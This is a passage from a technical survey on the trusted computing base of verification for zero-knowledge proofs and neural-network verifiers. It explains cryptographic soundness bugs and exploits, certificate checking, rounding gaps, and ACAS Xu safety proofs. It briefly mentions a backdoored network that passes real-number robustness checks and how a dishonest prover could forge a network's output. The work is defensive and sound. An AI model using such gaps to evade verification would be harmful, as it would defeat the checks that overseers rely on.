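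The libraries that programs use inside a zkVM can also be unsound. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a bug that their AI auditor, zkao, found in a library for OpenVM. The library checks equations between *pairings*, a cryptographic operation used in some digital signatures. To reduce computation, it takes a correction factor from the prover, which must belong to a small part of the field. The library did not fully check this, so a prover could choose a factor that made any pairing equation appear true. Chaliasos and Pham point out that OpenVM's own proof system was sound, since it correctly proved what the program did, including the faulty check.

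### Flaws in the proof system

An earlier Zcash flaw was in the mathematics that turns a solved set of constraints into a proof. Some proof systems need a one-off setup, which publishes values that provers and checkers later use. In the scheme behind Sprout, Zcash's first private pool, the setup also published values that should have stayed secret. According to OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), a prover could use them to bypass a consistency check and turn a valid proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another.

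The flaw was in the published paper, so even a faithful implementation of the scheme would have reproduced it. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered it in March 2018. According to Electric Coin Company, the company kept the flaw secret for almost eight months before the fix went live that October. When the company disclosed the flaw in February 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that some smaller cryptocurrencies were still vulnerable.

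Another group of failures involves the random challenges that a checker uses. A simple example is a proof that someone knows a secret $x$ with $y=g^x$, where everyone knows $g$ and $y$:

1. The prover picks a random $r$ and sends $t=g^r$.
2. The checker sends a random challenge $c$.
3. The prover answers with $s=r+cx$.
4. The checker tests whether $g^s=t\cdot y^c$.

The prover has to commit to $t$ before seeing $c$. To avoid this exchange of messages, most systems use the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, in which the prover computes $c$ by hashing the earlier values. The hash looks random and is hard to predict, so it can replace the checker's random choice.

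The hash has to include the statement, here $y$. If a programmer hashes only $t$, an attacker can choose $t$ and $s$ freely, compute $c$, and then solve the equation for $y$:

$$y=(g^s/t)^{1/c}.$$

The checker accepts, although the attacker does not know the secret behind this $y$. The attacker can't choose $y$ in advance, but that may not matter in a payment system, where hidden amounts look like random numbers.

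Trail of Bits found this kind of mistake in several proof systems in 2022 and named it Frozen Heart. Chaliasos and colleagues partly blame the original papers, which described what to hash incompletely.

### An attack on the theory

The security of even a correct Fiat–Shamir program usually rests on a proof that assumes the hash function is completely random, but a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can run. Cryptographers already knew of protocols that are secure under this assumption and insecure with any real hash function, but all of them were contrived.

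Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked GKR, a standard protocol named after its inventors. The attacker designs a circuit that computes the hash function as part of its own calculation, so the circuit can compute the challenge in advance. For any circuit and any chosen output, the attacker can build a second circuit that computes the same function and get the verifier to accept a proof that it gives the chosen output.

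Bruce Schneier's blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to real attacks, because the situations are still "highly contrived". The attack works only if the attacker chooses the circuit, so it can't be used against an ordinary circuit that someone else wrote. This doesn't protect users when a supplier provides both the program and the proof, much as an attacker who supplies a neural network can do more than one who supplies only images.

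### Attacks that leave no trace

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness, including any false values a cheating prover puts in it. In Orchard, the nullifiers from repeated spending look exactly like those from honest spending. Wilcox and colleagues therefore cannot rule out that someone exploited the flaw before Hornby found it.

They consider it unlikely, because many expert cryptographers had missed the flaw and Hornby had especially good tools. They have an interest in that conclusion, but they also say that users shouldn't have to rely on it.

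Zcash has one independent check, called a *turnstile*, which counts the coins that enter and leave each pool. Suppose honest users put 100 coins into Orchard and an attacker forges 30 more. The turnstile lets only 100 coins out. If the attacker withdraws the forged coins first, the last 30 honest coins are stuck, and the fraud becomes visible only then. The turnstile therefore protects the currency's total supply but not the people in the pool. It also cannot detect theft, which the flaw permitted if the attacker knew certain private details of a coin, though the owner would eventually find the coin missing.

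In July 2026, Zcash opened a new pool, Ironwood, partly so that coins leaving Orchard would pass through a turnstile. A user who replied to Wilcox and colleagues had already objected that a counterfeiter could move coins out first.

The older Sprout pool shows that a turnstile can't rule out counterfeiting. According to The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026), the upgrade of 5 November made the last 12,224 or so coins in Sprout, worth about $15 million, permanently unspendable. The pool never ran short, but a counterfeiter could still have exploited the 2018 flaw by withdrawing fake coins in place of real ones whose owners had lost their keys.

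### Confirmed losses

Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack when they wrote in 2024. By mid-2026 there were several.

The first two exploited an unfinished setup. Veil Cash, a privacy service, lost 2.9 ether, or about $5,000, in February 2026. A few days later the lottery FoomCash lost $2.26 million to the same flaw, according to Rekt's *Default Settings* (2026). Both used Groth16, a popular proof system in which a proof has three parts, $A$, $B$ and $C$. In simplified form, the checker tests whether

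$$A\cdot B=\alpha\cdot\beta+L\cdot\gamma+C\cdot\delta,$$

where α, β, γ and δ are constants from the setup and the checker computes $L$ from the statement. The last step of the setup should replace a placeholder for δ with a random value. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) explains that FoomCash's γ and δ were equal. An attacker could therefore send $A=\alpha$, $B=\beta$ and $C=-L$. The last two terms cancel, and the test succeeds for any statement, true or false. crypto.jobs' *Foom Cash Exploit Highlights Critical Need for Zero-Knowledge Protocol Security Expertise* (2026) reports that well-meaning hackers recovered about $1.84 million of the money.

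In June, attackers took about $2.15 million from Aztec Connect, a payment system built on the Ethereum blockchain. BlockSec (2026) traces the loss to a parameter that nobody had limited, which let the code that checked the proof and the code that paid out the money process different lists of transactions. A few days later, an older Aztec product lost about $2.17 million to a similar mismatch, as Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* describes. Aztec Labs could not repair that product because its code on the blockchain could not be changed.

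None of these four attacks, which took about $6.6 million before recoveries, exploited an under-constrained circuit, which is surprising because such bugs make up two thirds of the survey. Auditors may have caught most of them in time, or the bugs may be harder to exploit than a placeholder that someone forgot to replace. But the four known attacks all emptied public accounts, where anyone could see the money leave, and an attack on a hidden pool might have gone unnoticed.

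### Finding missing constraints

One way to find an under-constrained circuit is to check whether its inputs determine its outputs. Picus, a tool based on work published in 2023 by Shankara Pailoor, Yanju Chen and colleagues, makes two copies of the constraints, gives both the same inputs, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the outputs can differ. For the faulty zero test, the solver could return an input of 3 with the helper values 5 and 0, giving outputs of 0 and 1. With the second constraint restored, it would report that no such pair exists. Picus also uses simple rules to settle easy cases without the solver, such as $\text{out}=1-2\cdot\text{in}$, where the input clearly determines the output.

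Pailoor and colleagues tested their method on 163 circuits written in Circom, a popular circuit language. It settled 70% of them and found eight previously unknown vulnerabilities. Bugs in the solver could make the method miss a second solution. A more basic limit is that a circuit's output can be unique and still be wrong. For example, a zero test whose only constraint is $\text{out}=0$ would pass the check, although it gives the wrong answer for an input of 0.

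Fuzzers have to imitate a dishonest prover, because honest runs don't reveal missing constraints. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) does this for virtual machines. It combines programs that should give the same answer, so the correct result is known in advance. It then corrupts a value while the virtual machine is running and tries to produce a proof anyway. If the checker accepts a wrong result, a constraint is missing. Arguzz found eleven bugs in three of the six virtual machines tested. One of them, in RISC Zero code that auditors had already examined, earned a $50,000 bounty.

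A proof written in a proof assistant can cover every possible witness. A small example on Reservoir, Lean's package index, proves that a circuit for adding two 8-bit numbers is correct. The theorem assumes that both inputs are below 256. If the surrounding circuit doesn't enforce this, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply. Many of the bugs with unrestricted inputs arise this way.

The model in the proof assistant also has to match the circuit that runs. By early May 2026, oxarbitrage's *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* had described Lean proofs that reached from elliptic curves up to Orchard's circuit components, with no missing steps. Hornby found the missing constraint in Orchard's code a few weeks later. Halva, a tool in Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025), extracts the constraints from the circuit's own code to avoid a mismatch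 between model and code. A *Grant Application* to Zcash says that Halva exposed a soundness bug in a hash circuit already in use on the Scroll network. Axiom, a zero-knowledge company unrelated to Axiom Math, also starts from production code in its work on OpenVM. With this approach, the extraction program becomes part of the trusted computing base.

After the repair, zkSecurity formalised the whole circuit for Orchard transactions in Lean, as described in its *Audit of Zcash*. zkSecurity says this gives "high confidence" that the circuit follows the protocol's specification. But the audit lasted only a week, and zkSecurity warns in its report that parts without findings may still have bugs. Ironwood reuses the corrected circuit with minor changes, and The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* reports that the new pool has also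 undergone formal verification.

### A ReLU without a range check

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a particular neural network produced a particular output. The circuit then needs constraints for every layer, and ReLU is a typical source of trouble because a finite field has no natural order. Modulo 7, a developer might let 0 to 3 stand for themselves and let 4, 5 and 6 stand for −3, −2 and −1. If a neuron's input is $z$, its output $y$ should satisfy

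$$y\,(y-z)=0,\qquad y\in\{0,1,2,3\},\qquad y-z\in\{0,1,2,3\}.$$

The equation allows only two outputs, 0 and $z$. The other two conditions are *range checks*, which make the prover choose the larger one. If $z=2$, an output of 0 makes $y-z$ equal to −2, which is 5 modulo 7 and fails the second range check. If $z=-2$, an output of −2 fails the first.

Range checks take many more constraints than the equation, because a common method splits each number into binary digits and constrains every digit separately. If a developer leaves them out, the prover can set any positive neuron to 0 or let a negative value through. For example, if the correct scores are ReLU(2) = 2 for "cat" and ReLU(1) = 1 for "dog", the prover can set the first to 0, and the checker will accept a proof that the network answered "dog", even though the weights and image are genuine. In a network with $k$ neurons without range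 checks, the prover can search through up to $2^k$ combinations for one that gives the desired answer.

A missing check can be even worse in rescaling. Circuits usually represent fractions as whole numbers, so after a multiplication they may have to divide the result $z$ by, say, 16. The prover supplies a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$, and the circuit checks that $z=16q+r$. For $z=37$, the honest values are $q=2$ and $r=5$. Without a range check that keeps $r$ between 0 and 15, the prover can give the neuron whatever value they like, for example by claiming $q=50$ and $r=-763$.

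## Checkable certificates for neural network properties

A certificate for a robustness claim has to cover infinitely many inputs, unlike a zero-knowledge proof about a neural network, which typically covers only one. The certificate divides the inputs into finitely many cases and shows, with a few lines of arithmetic for each, that none contains a counterexample. A checker can repeat this arithmetic, so the trusted computing base includes the checker instead of the verifier.

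### One certificate in full

Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between 0 and 2 and the output

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, so the claim $y\le 1$ is true. But interval reasoning bounds each ReLU separately. The first can reach 2 and the second can be 0, so it proves only $y\le 2$.

To certify the claim, suppose it is false for some $x$. Then $y\ge 1+d$ for some $d>0$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of the two ReLUs, so $a=y+b$. Since $x$ is never negative, $x=a$. The certificate then splits into cases by the sign of $x-1$.

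If $x\le 1$, the second ReLU outputs 0, and we can add five lines:

$$\begin{aligned}y&\ge 1+d\\ 1&\ge x\\ x&=a\\ a&=y+b\\ b&=0\end{aligned}$$

The left sides add up to $y+1+x+a+b$ and the right sides to $1+d+x+a+y+b$. Everything except $d$ cancels, which leaves $0\ge d$.

If $x\ge 1$, the second ReLU outputs $b=x-1$, and four lines are enough:

$$\begin{aligned}y&\ge 1+d\\ x&=a\\ a&=y+b\\ b&=x-1\end{aligned}$$

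Adding them again gives $0\ge d$. Both cases contradict $d>0$, and together they cover every $x$, so the claim has no counterexample.

### Farkas multipliers

Usually some lines have to be multiplied by numbers, called *Farkas multipliers*, before they cancel. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear equations and inequalities has no solution, some choice of multipliers combines them into an obvious contradiction.

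Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give an example with two ReLUs in a row. When both are positive, the network satisfies

$$x_1-x_2-b_1=0,\qquad b_1-f_1=0,\qquad -2f_1-b_2=0,$$

where $x_1$ is at least 2, $x_2$ is at most 1 and $b_2$ is at least 0. The multipliers −2, −2 and 1 turn the three equations into

$$-2x_1+2x_2-b_2=0.$$

But the left side is at most $-4+2-0=-2$, so this case is impossible. The certificate for the case is just the list of multipliers.

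The checker only multiplies, adds and compares. It can avoid rounding entirely because every finite floating-point weight is exactly a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The verifier can still use fast, inexact arithmetic to find the multipliers because, as with Neumaier and Shcherbina's safe bounds, a slightly wrong multiplier still gives a true inequality, though perhaps not a contradiction. Such an error might make the checker reject a certificate for a true claim, but it won't make the checker accept one for a false claim.

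### The proof tree

Isac and colleagues added certificates to the verifier Marabou. Each certificate is a tree. The root holds the equations and bounds for the network and the property, each split creates one branch for each state of a ReLU, and each leaf holds the multipliers for a contradiction. The checker works through the tree as follows:

1. It confirms that the root matches the question the user asked.
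2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches cover both states of a ReLU in the network, and adds the conditions for each branch.
3. At each leaf, it combines the equations with the given multipliers and confirms that the bounds rule out the result.

Marabou also tightens the bounds on neurons during its search, often thousands of times. Storing a proof of each new bound would waste memory, especially since many bounds never contribute to the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore keep only two lists of multipliers per variable, one each for its current lower and upper bounds, and update them as the bounds improve.

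Some bounds follow from how ReLU works rather than from a linear equation. For example, a ReLU's output is never below its input, so if the output is at most 5, the input is too. The certificate records the new bound as a *lemma* along with the rule that justifies it, and the checker accepts only rules on a fixed list. A wrong rule on that list would be a soundness bug in the checker.

### Checking a million leaves

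Isac and colleagues tested Marabou on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with about 13,000 weights in total. The tests covered four properties per network, and Marabou returned "proved" for 113 of the 180 queries.

The 113 certificates had over 1.46 million leaves in total, of which only 77, or about one in 19,000, failed the check. A single failed leaf makes a certificate incomplete, so 16 of the certificates were incomplete. Isac and colleagues gave the failed leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which confirmed in under 20 seconds each that they contained no counterexample. If cvc5 was correct, Marabou's answers were right and only the multipliers were faulty, probably because of rounding. For those 16 answers, cvc5 is part of the trusted computing base unless it produces its own proof.

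Producing the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. However, the test did not cover all of Marabou, because Isac and colleagues switched off parts that could not yet produce proofs. They left preprocessing on, but it simplifies the problem before the certificate begins, so a mistake there would go unnoticed.

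The experiment exposed no false "proved" answers. Checking certificates would have caught the false "proved" answers that Marabou gave on vision transformers in 2023, because a false property has no valid certificate. But the method of Isac and colleagues covers only piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU, and transformers use others. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) likewise says that the tool's proof mode supports only some of its features.

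Size is another obstacle. The ACAS Xu certificates averaged about 13,000 leaves, or roughly four million numbers per certificate if each leaf has one multiplier per neuron. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), call such proofs "extremely large" and look for ways to shrink them. A better format is unlikely to solve the problem completely, because if every true property of this kind had a polynomial-size certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

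### Checkers with exact arithmetic

Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. It avoids division, which makes it more stable, but its sums can still contain rounding errors. In the network Zombori and colleagues built, three solvers rounded away a 1 in a sum with $10^{17}$, and a floating-point checker could do the same.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement proof checker written in Imandra, a commercial programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker calculates in exact fractions, and the theorem prover can prove properties of the checker's code. When the paper was published, the developers had proved only some of the linear algebra that the checker relies on.

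*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) compares the Imandra checker with Marabou's own checker on 90 queries. The Imandra checker took about 106 seconds and Marabou's took about 0.05, a slowdown of some 2,000 times. The slowdown comes partly from using exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators tend to get longer with every operation. In the version published in 2025, Desmartin and colleagues report a full proof of certificate correctness. Users still have to trust Imandra itself and the software that compiles and runs the checker.

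### Certificates for bound propagation

α,β-CROWN gets its speed from bound propagation. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, it can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

Its linear bounds could also serve as certificates. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two neurons:

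$$z_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-\tfrac34),\qquad z_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-\tfrac34).$$

The certificate proves the claim $z_1+z_2\le\tfrac12$ from the bounds $z_1\le x_1/4$ and $z_2\le x_2/4$. A checker can confirm the first bound by comparing its two sides at the ends of the range, where both are 0 at $x_1=0$ and both are 1/4 at $x_1=1$. Because ReLU is convex, $z_1$ cannot rise above the straight line $x_1/4$ between those points. Adding the two bounds gives $z_1+z_2\le(x_1+x_2)/4\le\tfrac12$ without splitting into cases.

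*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one set of multipliers grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. It makes no claims about performance on real networks.

A certificate for α,β-CROWN would have to record the tool's case splits and the lines and multipliers it chose for each case. The tool already computes these, so writing them out seems feasible. But Kaulen and colleagues describe further steps, such as cutting planes and a 2025 addition that discards parts of a case, and each would need its own justification. An exact checker would also have to repeat the calculations for every remaining case without a graphics processor's fast floating-point arithmetic. Published work on such certificates appears to consist mainly of designs and small examples, so users still have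 to trust the fastest verifiers.

### Verifying the verifier

Developers could instead prove the verifier itself correct, so that it doesn't need to produce certificates. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool such as Marabou, a complex library for several platforms. Such a proof is more realistic for a simpler method.

Tobler and colleagues (2025) used Lipschitz bounds in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. Their program computes the Lipschitz constants once per network and then makes only a quick comparison for each image. They verified both stages in Dafny, the program verifier that IronFleet's developers also used. Dafny relies on an SMT solver, normally Z3, so the proof depends on a type of program in which fuzzers have found many soundness bugs.

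The first stage needs the *spectral norm* of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Some standard methods approach this number from below, which would be unsafe, but Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular direction by 4, so its norm is 4. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is always an upper bound, here $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Multiplying the transposed matrix by the original squares both stretches, to 9 and 16. The same formula then gives about 18.36, and the square root of that, 4.28, is a tighter bound on the original norm. Another round gives 4.05.

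On the networks Murray tested, the simple bound without iteration was 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer. These factors multiply across layers, so the final bound would have been useless.

### What a proof over the real numbers leaves open

Let $N$ be the network as a function on real numbers and $\hat N$ the program that runs. The theorem about Tobler and colleagues' certifier takes the exact scores $N(x)$ and concludes that $N(x')$ has the same predicted class for every $x'$ within ε. Rounding can separate the theorem from the running system in three places:

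- The certifier's own calculations could round. Tobler and colleagues prevent this by using exact fractions.
- The certifier receives the scores $\hat N(x)$, not $N(x)$, so the theorem's starting condition may be false.
- The network's answer for a nearby image comes from $\hat N(x')$, which the conclusion doesn't mention.

Murray's method closes the last two gaps by subtracting two error allowances from the margin, one for $x$ and one that covers every possible $x'$. The error formula is valid only if no number overflows, but ruling out overflow requires knowing how large the errors can be. Murray avoids a circular argument by working forward one layer at a time from the input, where the error is zero. Each layer's error bound limits the numbers that enter the next layer, which shows that the next layer can't overflow and that its error bound is therefore valid.

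These worst-case allowances are often far larger than the real errors. When a network hasn't been deployed yet, Murray also runs it in double precision. The single-precision error at $x$ is at most the measured difference between the two runs plus a tiny worst-case error for the double-precision run. On CIFAR-10, this measurement alone raises the result from 16.96% to 25.57%, which is most of the improvement. The rest comes from also using the double-precision run to bound the size of values inside the network.

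There are far too many values of $x'$ to measure the errors at each one, so Murray takes the size of each layer's output at $x$ and adds the most that a change of ε could contribute.

Murray's faster, double-precision calculation of the spectral norms is also a Gram iteration, with a bound on the rounding error added at each step.

Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the Rocq proofs and then audited the definitions, axioms and main statements. The Python program that applies the theorems is unverified and has about 2,000 lines. Its real-number part exactly reproduces the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' certifier on three networks, but the new floating-point part has only been audited. The theorems exclude activation functions such as tanh, because computing them introduces further rounding.

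### Cost, size and trust

| | Marabou certificates | Tobler and colleagues | Murray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | Linear conditions on inputs and outputs | Robustness in Euclidean distance | Robustness in Euclidean distance |
| Largest network in the tests above | 13,000 weights | Over 1.5 million weights | About 4.2 million weights |
| Main cost | The search, then a check of every leaf | Up to tens of hours per network, then a quick check per image | Seconds to minutes per network, then 2–16 milliseconds per image |
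| Covers rounding when the network runs | No | No | Yes |
| Still trusted | The checker and Marabou's preprocessing | Dafny, its solver and its compiler | Rocq and the Python program |

The table makes the Lipschitz method look better than it is for general use. Its networks were specially trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, whereas Marabou can handle ordinary ReLU networks. Marabou can also prove properties other than robustness, such as that a collision-avoidance network never gives a certain warning when the other aircraft is far away. Lipschitz bounds also leave many cases undecided. On CIFAR-10, the real-number check certified 46.1% of the test images and attacks showed that at least 33.4% were not robust, leaving about a fifth undecided.

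An exact certificate check would reject the false proof that Zombori and colleagues obtained from MIPVerify, because exact arithmetic preserves the 1 that floating-point rounding loses. It would not detect the Order3 backdoor of Szász and colleagues, because that network is robust over the real numbers.

A certificate can account for rounding by including a bound on the error in its equations. In the first example, suppose rounding can move the network's output by at most $e$. The line $a=y+b$ then becomes $a+e\ge y+b$, and adding the lines in either case gives $e\ge d$ instead of $0\ge d$. The certificate now proves only that the output is at most $1+e$, which is also true of the running network. The checker would also need evidence for the value of $e$, for instance from an error formula like Murray's.

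## What a minimal trusted computing base for AI verification would contain

A trusted computing base can be small in the sense that it contains few lines of code, rests on few assumptions, or is easy for a person to audit, and shrinking it in one sense can enlarge it in another. For example, Comparator users who run both nanoda and Lean's official kernel only have to assume that one of the two is correct, as Lean's documentation explains, but the second kernel adds thousands of lines of code.

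Even short text can be hard to audit. One specification for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away, and only someone who knows the system well can tell whether that number is right.

It helps to ask how much each component adds to the risk. If a guarantee needs $n$ components to be correct, and component $i$ is wrong with probability $p_i$, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most

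$$p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n.$$

Removing a component lowers this bound by that component's own term, and whatever replaces it adds a new one.

### The trust list for ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the "intruder". Its designers computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network once a second, based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude. The network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. The options are a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear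 of conflict", which means no turn.

One property, φ3, covers an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the aircraft. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score whenever

$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad |\theta|\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960.$$

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second.

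Suppose Marabou reports φ3 as proved for one network, without a certificate. Anyone who concludes that the aircraft will turn in this situation trusts all of the following:

1. φ3 expresses the right requirement, including its constants and units.
2. The verified file is the network that the aircraft will consult in this situation.
3. Marabou reads the file correctly, scales the inputs correctly and doesn't change the problem during preprocessing.
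4. Marabou's search, its floating-point arithmetic and any solver it calls give the right answer.
5. The compiler, libraries, operating system and computer behind Marabou work correctly.
6. The aircraft carries the same weights.
7. The program that runs the network, and the compiler that built it, introduce no error large enough to change the advice.
8. The aircraft's processor and memory work correctly.
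9. The sensors are accurate, and the aircraft follows the advice.

Item 2 is easy to get wrong. Katz and colleagues list the nine altitude times as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the same list with 50 in place of 40. An engineer who used the wrong list could apply a valid proof to the wrong situation.

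Item 1 is a bigger problem. The aircraft in φ3 approach each other at at least 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. Bak and Tran count anything closer than 500 feet at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision. φ3 is a sensible check on the network, but the advice it requires comes too late to prevent a collision.

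### Replacing the layers

Engineers could shrink most of this list with methods from earlier sections:

| Change | What leaves the base | What enters it | Ready for ACAS Xu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited specification | Slips in constants, units and network numbering | The auditors' judgement | For φ3 and similar properties |
| Exact arithmetic | Rounding errors in the proof | A library for large integers | Yes, but slow |
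| Certificate with a verified checker | The verifier's search and any solver it calls | The checker and the prover that verified it | For most of the "proved" answers tested |
| Integer inference in a fixed order | Differences in rounding between machines | Exact rules for rounding between layers | Inference yes, certificates apparently not |
| Hash of the deployed files | Mix-ups and swapped files | The hash function and the loading program | Yes |
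| Verified or diversely compiled build | The compiler | A proof assistant, or a second compiler | On ordinary processors |
| Hardware attestation | Unnoticed changes to the software | The chip maker's keys | Yes |
| Redundant processors | Isolated hardware faults | The voting mechanism | Yes |

Exact arithmetic belongs in the checker rather than the search, which it would slow too much. Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations from the originals if the error exceeded a millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this raises confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness.

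For the 16 ACAS Xu certificates that Isac and colleagues needed cvc5 to complete, that solver stays in the base.

Users may also be tempted to skip part of the check to save time. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* reports that the first Imandra checker was about twice as slow as Marabou's own when it ignored Marabou's lemmas about ReLU, and about 150 times slower when it included them. Skipping the lemmas puts Marabou's reasoning about ReLU back into the trusted computing base.

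Verifying the checker means proving two things. The first, which Desmartin and colleagues call the core, is that an accepted list of multipliers rules out a solution. The second is that the program, as written, covers both sides of every case split and accepts only valid bounds. Their published proof establishes both. Removing Marabou's preprocessing from the trusted base as well would require the checker to build the equations from the network file itself, which would add a short file reader.

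Integer inference suits these networks well. No neuron has more than 50 inputs, so a sum of 8-bit products never comes close to overflowing a 32-bit total. But each quantized network would need a new certificate.

Because the networks have only five inputs, engineers could also check them without a verifier. Bak and Tran describe adding a step that rounds the inputs to a grid before the network runs, which leaves a finite number of cases to test. On a grid of 500 feet, 1.5 degrees and 100 feet per second, each network has fewer than two billion possible inputs. Testing them all takes about 25 trillion multiplications, or several hours on an ordinary processor. If the test uses the same program as the aircraft, it includes every rounding error the aircraft would make.

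The method needs very little extra code, but nobody can audit two billion results by hand, and the computer must not make any unnoticed mistake that hides a violation. Rounding the inputs also usually makes the advice slightly worse. The method is infeasible for images, since even 784 black-or-white pixels have $2^{784}$ combinations.

### Binding a certificate to the weights

A *cryptographic hash* turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits, such that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. The checker can hash the exact bytes from which it built its equations and print the hash with its answer. A small loading program on the aircraft then hashes the weights before using them, and does not start if the two hashes differ.

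One hash should cover all 45 networks, the table that selects among them, the input scaling, the specification and the program that runs the networks. If each network had its own certificate and hash instead, someone could swap the network for "previous advice: weak left" with the one for "weak right". Both files would still match valid certificates, but the aircraft would use the wrong network. The hash should also cover the length of each part. Otherwise, the parts "12" and "3" would produce the same bytes when joined as "1" and "23".

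The hash has to be long because the supplier may write both files. Finding a file that matches a given 256-bit hash takes about $2^{256}$ attempts, but a supplier who can vary both a safe network and a dangerous one needs only about $2^{128}$ to find a pair with the same hash. Neither search is feasible. With a 64-bit hash, the supplier would need only about $2^{32}$ (four billion) attempts, which a laptop can manage.

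Engineers must compute the hash after all conversion is finished. If a compiler merges layers or quantizes weights later, the loading program will correctly reject the result.

### Building and running the program

These networks don't need a graphics processor. One decision a second takes about 13,000 multiplications, which even Silver, a slow but verified processor, should be able to handle. The program is a short loop, so CompCert or CakeML could compile it, or engineers could use diverse double-compiling to check an ordinary compiler.

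With *attestation*, a chip uses a built-in key to sign the hash of the software it has loaded. This identifies the software, but a faulty chip can sign the correct hash and then miscalculate. Taking the majority result from three processors can correct for one that miscalculates, provided the others don't have the same fault.

Each of these parts exists, but no single proof connects them all. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "verification chains from the hardware level upward" as a research aim.

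### What no design removes

Even after all these changes, users would have to trust the specification, the model of the environment, the checker's logic and some physical assumptions.

For ACAS Xu, the model of the environment mattered most. Katz and colleagues proved φ3 and a similar property, φ4, for all 42 networks they tested. These properties concern a single run of a network, but a collision depends on how the aircraft moves over many seconds. Bak and Tran therefore modelled whole encounters under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

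They rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid and worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. If they reached a state where the aircraft were still too far apart for the system to be active, the collision could happen in the rounded system. They then replayed the encounter without the rounding.

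The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one tail chase, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. No verifier had made a mistake. Random testing would have struggled to find the worst cases. On average, 1.5 million simulated encounters at a constant altitude contained about 17 collisions, and when the altitude difference was changing, most batches of that size contained none.

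Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but their model checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

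### What Guaranteed Safe AI requires

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-risk AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should overestimate the range of possible effects.

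They rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. For world models, level 0 is no explicit model, level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of physics. At level 5, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary. φ3 arguably reaches level 5, but only because it concerns a network's inputs and outputs, not collisions.

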